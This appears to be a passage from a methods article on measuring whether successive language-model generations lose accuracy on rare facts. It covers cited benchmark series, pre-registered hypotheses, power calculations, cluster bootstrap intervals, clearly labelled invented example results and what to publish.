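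Release date matters because later models may have trained on the test questions, and earlier ones may have learned facts that have since changed. The designer can avoid the second problem by choosing facts that don't change, such as birth years.

### Real series rise, fall and recover

Some lineages improve with each generation. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested four OpenAI models on the same 615 questions. Scores rose from 63.9% for GPT-4 Turbo to 80.7% for GPT-4.1, 84.9% for GPT-5 and 87.2% for GPT-5.4. The share of complete answers also rose, from 13.2% to 47.6%, so the gain didn't come only from partial credit.

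Some model families lose an ability and then recover it. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), scores for advice restraint fell sharply between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, by 2.36 points, although the average over all the measures hid the drop. GPT-5.4 regained 1.71 of those points. A study that stopped at GPT-5 could have mistaken the drop for the start of a decline.

Scores can also fall from one generation to the next, against the usual direction. *AutoLab* (2026) compared four pairs of successive models on 36 research and engineering tasks, using the same harness. Three of the newer models scored higher than their predecessors, but Qwen 3.6 Plus scored lower than Qwen 3.5 Plus. Qwen 3.6 Plus was still strong at developing models, but its scores on several other kinds of task fell to zero or nearly zero.

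The most detailed example of irregular movement comes from systems engineering. A requirement states what a system must do, and a badly written one can cause expensive mistakes later. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) tested five OpenAI and five Anthropic models on finding faults in 13 requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station. Each model checked every requirement in nine categories, making 117 judgements, and repeated the whole task 100 times. Experts had found a fault in about 26% of the 117, or roughly 30.

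| Model | Faults found, median (%) | Standard deviation between runs (points) | False alarms, median (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1.7 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 10.3 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 11.8 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40 | 8.6 | 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30 | 12.9 | 25 |

Of the ten pairs in this series, the later model found more faults in six and fewer in four. If order made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the later models would occur 41% of the time, so there is no sign of a trend in either direction. There is better evidence that GPT-5 was unusually good at this task, because it also found the most faults in a second set of 20 requirements written by students. Its median there was 61%, compared with 42% for GPT-5.4 and 53% for GPT-5.5.

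Shefa and colleagues also report that results often vary more from run to run in newer models. GPT-4o found almost nothing, so its results could hardly vary. Among the later models, GPT-5.5 varied most on the first set but GPT-5.1 varied most on the second, so the spread doesn't grow steadily across generations.

The Anthropic series mixes Opus and Sonnet models. Its only fall is from Sonnet 4.5, which found 13% of the faults in the first set, to the slightly later Opus 4.5, which found 10%. Within each tier the share rose each time, from 3% to 10% to 33% for the Opus models and from 13% to 27% for the Sonnet models.

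A hundred runs give a good measure of how much the answers vary between runs, but they don't make up for having only 13 requirements and about 30 faults. The drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 on the first set is about six faults, and a different 13 requirements might have produced a different drop.

### A complete design

A designer who wants to know whether one lineage is narrowing could test five generations from the same tier on 300 rare items and 300 matched common ones. Each item has five wordings, the original and four that should be equally easy. Each model answers every wording ten times, so the test takes

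5 generations × 600 items × 5 wordings × 10 attempts = 150,000 calls.

The closest published precedent for this design is Kaplan (2026), *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which tests whether retraining changes a model's behaviour, such as its willingness to comply with harmful requests. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of most questions and had each model answer everything twice to measure the noise. The designer here can measure noise without extra calls by running five of the ten attempts in one week and five in another. Kaplan found that an unchanged model's scores could differ by about 3 points between servers, so the weekly results may differ by more than the randomness in the model's answers would explain.

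Before running the test, the designer writes down three hypotheses and the smallest change that would matter for each:

1. The rare score minus the common score falls from generation to generation, by at least 5 points in total. This is the main hypothesis.
2. The rare score itself falls by at least 5 points in total.
3. The drop from the original wording to the other four grows by at least 3 points in total.

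Five points is a reasonable threshold because a drop of that size would mean about one more failure a week for someone who makes 20 rare requests a week. The designer has to set the threshold before seeing the results. As Zhang and Yang note, a threshold taken from the results can rule out larger effects, but it can't show that a model hasn't changed in any way that matters.

The designer then checks that the test can detect a change this small. According to Kaplan, the smallest change that a test detects 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. If a pilot shows that the change in the gap has a standard deviation of 30 points across item pairs, the standard error for 300 pairs is 30/√300, or 1.7 points, so the test can detect a change of about 4.9 points. If the standard deviation were 45 points, the designer would need more than twice as many pairs to detect the same change.

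*Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) offers a five-line template for such a plan. One line is an instruction to recalculate the smallest detectable change and reconsider any borderline result if the two models disagree on more items than expected.

### From single items to a trend

The calculation starts with a single pair of items, such as the birth years of the cartoonists Doğan Güzel (rare) and Charles Schulz (common). Suppose the first generation gives Güzel's correctly in 41 of 50 calls and the fifth in 31, a fall of 20 percentage points, while the count for Schulz's rises from 44 to 47, a gain of 6 points. This pair then contributes −26 points to the change in the gap between the rare and common items. The designer averages the contributions of all 300 pairs.

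These are invented results for the whole test, in per cent and percentage points. The common and rare scores average all five wordings, and the scores by wording average all 600 items.

| Generation | Common | Rare | Rare − common | Original wording | Other four wordings | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 62 | −18 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 83 | 63 | −20 | 76.6 | 72.1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 86 | 61 | −25 | 77.9 | 72.4 | 5.5 |
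| 4 | 88 | 59 | −29 | 77.1 | 72.6 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 90 | 56 | −34 | 76.6 | 72.1 | 4.5 |

The gap widened by 16 points from the first generation to the fifth. A straight line fitted to all five values gives the average change per generation. If *D*₁ to *D*₅ are the five values of rare minus common,

slope = [2(*D*₅ − *D*₁) + (*D*₄ − *D*₂)] ÷ 10 = [2(−16) + (−9)] ÷ 10 = −4.1 points.

The average score over all 600 items rose from 71% to 73%. On an ordinary benchmark with 2% rare items, the same models would have gained almost 10 points.

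### Intervals that keep item families together

The designer also has to show how much these changes depend on which items the test happened to include. The cluster bootstrap estimates this by resampling. A program draws 300 pairs at random from the 300 in the test, putting each back after drawing it, so some pairs appear more than once and others not at all. Each draw includes all of the pair's wordings and attempts, across all generations. The program recalculates the changes, repeats the process 10,000 times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

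Drawing single calls instead would make the intervals too narrow, because 50 calls on one item are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. If the correlation between results on the same item is *ρ*, *n* calls provide as much information about the average as

*n* ÷ [1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1)]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 50 calls count as only about two. In practice the difference varies. Keeping related results together widened the intervals by 11% to 27% in *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, and by about half in *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026).

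Pairs can also be related to each other. For example, if 40 of them ask for cartoonists' birth years, they may become harder together. *SameFact* (2026), a test of responses to safety information, first resampled matched pairs, then repeated the analysis by resampling whole families of templates. The designer can do the same by resampling all the cartoonist pairs as one group.

Suppose the resampling gives these intervals.

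| Measure | Change from first to fifth generation (points) | 95% interval | Smallest change of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare − common | −16.0 | −19.4 to −12.6 | −5 |
| Rare | −6.0 | −8.8 to −3.2 | −5 |
| Drop from original to other wordings | −0.5 | −2.3 to +1.3 | +3 |

The results support the main hypothesis, since the whole interval for the gap is below −5 and the gap widened at every step. The evidence for the second hypothesis is weaker because the interval for the drop in the rare score includes losses smaller than 5 points. The rare score also rose between the first and second generations, so only nine of the ten pairs of generations show a decline, just enough to pass the Mann-Kendall test.

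Brittleness didn't grow by as much as 3 points. The designer can also claim that it stayed about the same, because the 90% interval, −2.0 to +1.0, lies entirely within 3 points of zero.

In this example, the lineage has narrowed in absolute terms on rare items without becoming more brittle. The intervals show how the result might differ with other items of the same kind, but not how another lineage or a sixth generation would perform. If random drift made the gap equally likely to widen or narrow at each step, it would still widen four times in a row one time in 16. A second lineage with the same pattern would make drift a much less likely explanation.

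### Four patterns and their rival explanations

The same design can produce other results, as in the invented cases below. In each, the designer has to rule out at least one other explanation before accepting the obvious one.

| Pattern | Common items | Rare items | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores rise | 80 → 90 | 62 → 73 | The rare items leaked |
| Rare rises more slowly | 80 → 90 | 62 → 65 | The gap depends on the scale or the items' difficulty |
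| Rare falls | 80 → 90 | 62 → 56 | The new model suits the prompt less well |
| Scores hold, wordings diverge | 80 → 80 | 62 → 62 | The program can't read some replies |

**Both scores rise.** This normally means there is no competence narrowing. To rule out leaks, the designer gives the first and last generations a fresh set of pairs. Longer reasoning could also be making up for a loss. Kaplan fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful. With reasoning on, its answers to questions about self-interest were about as good as those of a model trained only on correct advice, but they were 30 points worse with reasoning off. Lost knowledge may be harder to hide than altered behaviour, but a designer who can turn reasoning off should test both ways.

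**Accuracy rises more slowly on rare items than on common ones.** This is relative narrowing if the difference also appears in log-odds, as it does here. Starting accuracy matters too, since rare items may improve more slowly just because they are harder. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* reports that accuracy falls nonlinearly as facts become rarer. The designer can compare rare and common items that are equally hard for an outside model. If the gap still grows, difficulty alone doesn't explain it.

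A fall in performance on rare cases would be absolute narrowing, but a prompt written for an old model can make a new one look worse. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a search result is relevant. Switching from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 lost 4.8% of the old model's correct judgements with one prompt and 11.5% with another. The designer should therefore repeat the comparison with a second prompt and check the other run settings. If the fall remains, it affects users whatever the cause, but attributing it to the new generation's training would also require ruling out that the new model is smaller.

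Suppose the first generation scores 75% on the original wording, 72% on paraphrases, 71% with new names, 69% with typos and 68% with padding. The fifth scores 80%, 76%, 75%, 71% and 53% on the same versions. Both generations average 71%, but padding lowers the fifth's score by 27 points from the original wording, compared with 7 for the first. Before calling this brittleness, the designer has to count the replies that the scoring program couldn't parse.

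### A smaller version

A team with little money should cut repeated attempts first. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) compared ways to spend a fixed number of model calls on MMLU. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the uncertainty in the average score, and prompt wording for less than 3%. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the calls first on new questions and then on new wordings.

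The team could keep all 300 pairs, use the original and one altered wording, ask each once, and test four generations. That takes 4 × 600 × 2 = 4,800 calls, about 3% of the number in the full design. Four is the smallest number of generations for which a steady decline would occur by chance less than 5% of the time if all orderings of the scores were equally likely.

The cost is precision. Wang found that, with one attempt per question, the variance of the difference between two models is usually about *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is a model's accuracy. With accuracies of 60% on rare items and 85% on common ones, the standard error of the change in the gap is

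√[(0.24 + 0.13) ÷ 300] = 0.035,

or 3.5 points. The smallest change the team could reliably detect would be about 10 points, or slightly less with the second wording. The smaller test could therefore find a widening of 16 points, as in the example, but would often miss one of 5.

Cutting the number of items much further is risky. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which used 20 items, one result had a *p*-value of 0.025 by the usual formula and 0.18 after resampling. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that running a small pilot and then giving more attempts to the items whose results vary most can be less efficient than giving every item the same number of attempts.

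If a language model grades the answers, adding a second judge may reduce uncertainty more than adding a second prompt wording. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. For the statistical analysis, the team can use *evalci* (2026), a Python library that resamples whole groups, corrects for multiple comparisons and calculates power.

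A small test that finds no change doesn't show that nothing changed. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) estimates that showing that two models score within 2 points of each other takes at least 749 items on GPQA and 2,164 on MMLU. MMLU needs more because a larger share of its answers flipped after compression. Successive generations usually differ more than a model and its compressed copy, so comparing them would probably take even more items.

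### What to publish

For others to repeat the test, the report on it has to include:

- the exact name, tier, price and release date of every model, the dates of the test, and any lineages or generations left out, with the reason
- the rule for choosing rare items and matching them with common ones, together with every retired item and its wordings
- the prompts, run settings, scoring program and judge
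- the hypotheses and smallest changes of interest, with proof of when the designer fixed them, and every later departure from the plan
- the score of every attempt, labelled by model, pair and wording, and the full replies wherever they don't reveal items still in use
- the analysis code, including the starting number for the random resampling

Miller also recommends publishing the difference between each pair of models, the standard error of that difference, and the correlation between the two models' scores. Other researchers can calculate these themselves if they have the score of every attempt. They can also add the next generation when it appears, provided the designer lets them use the private items or runs the new model for them.
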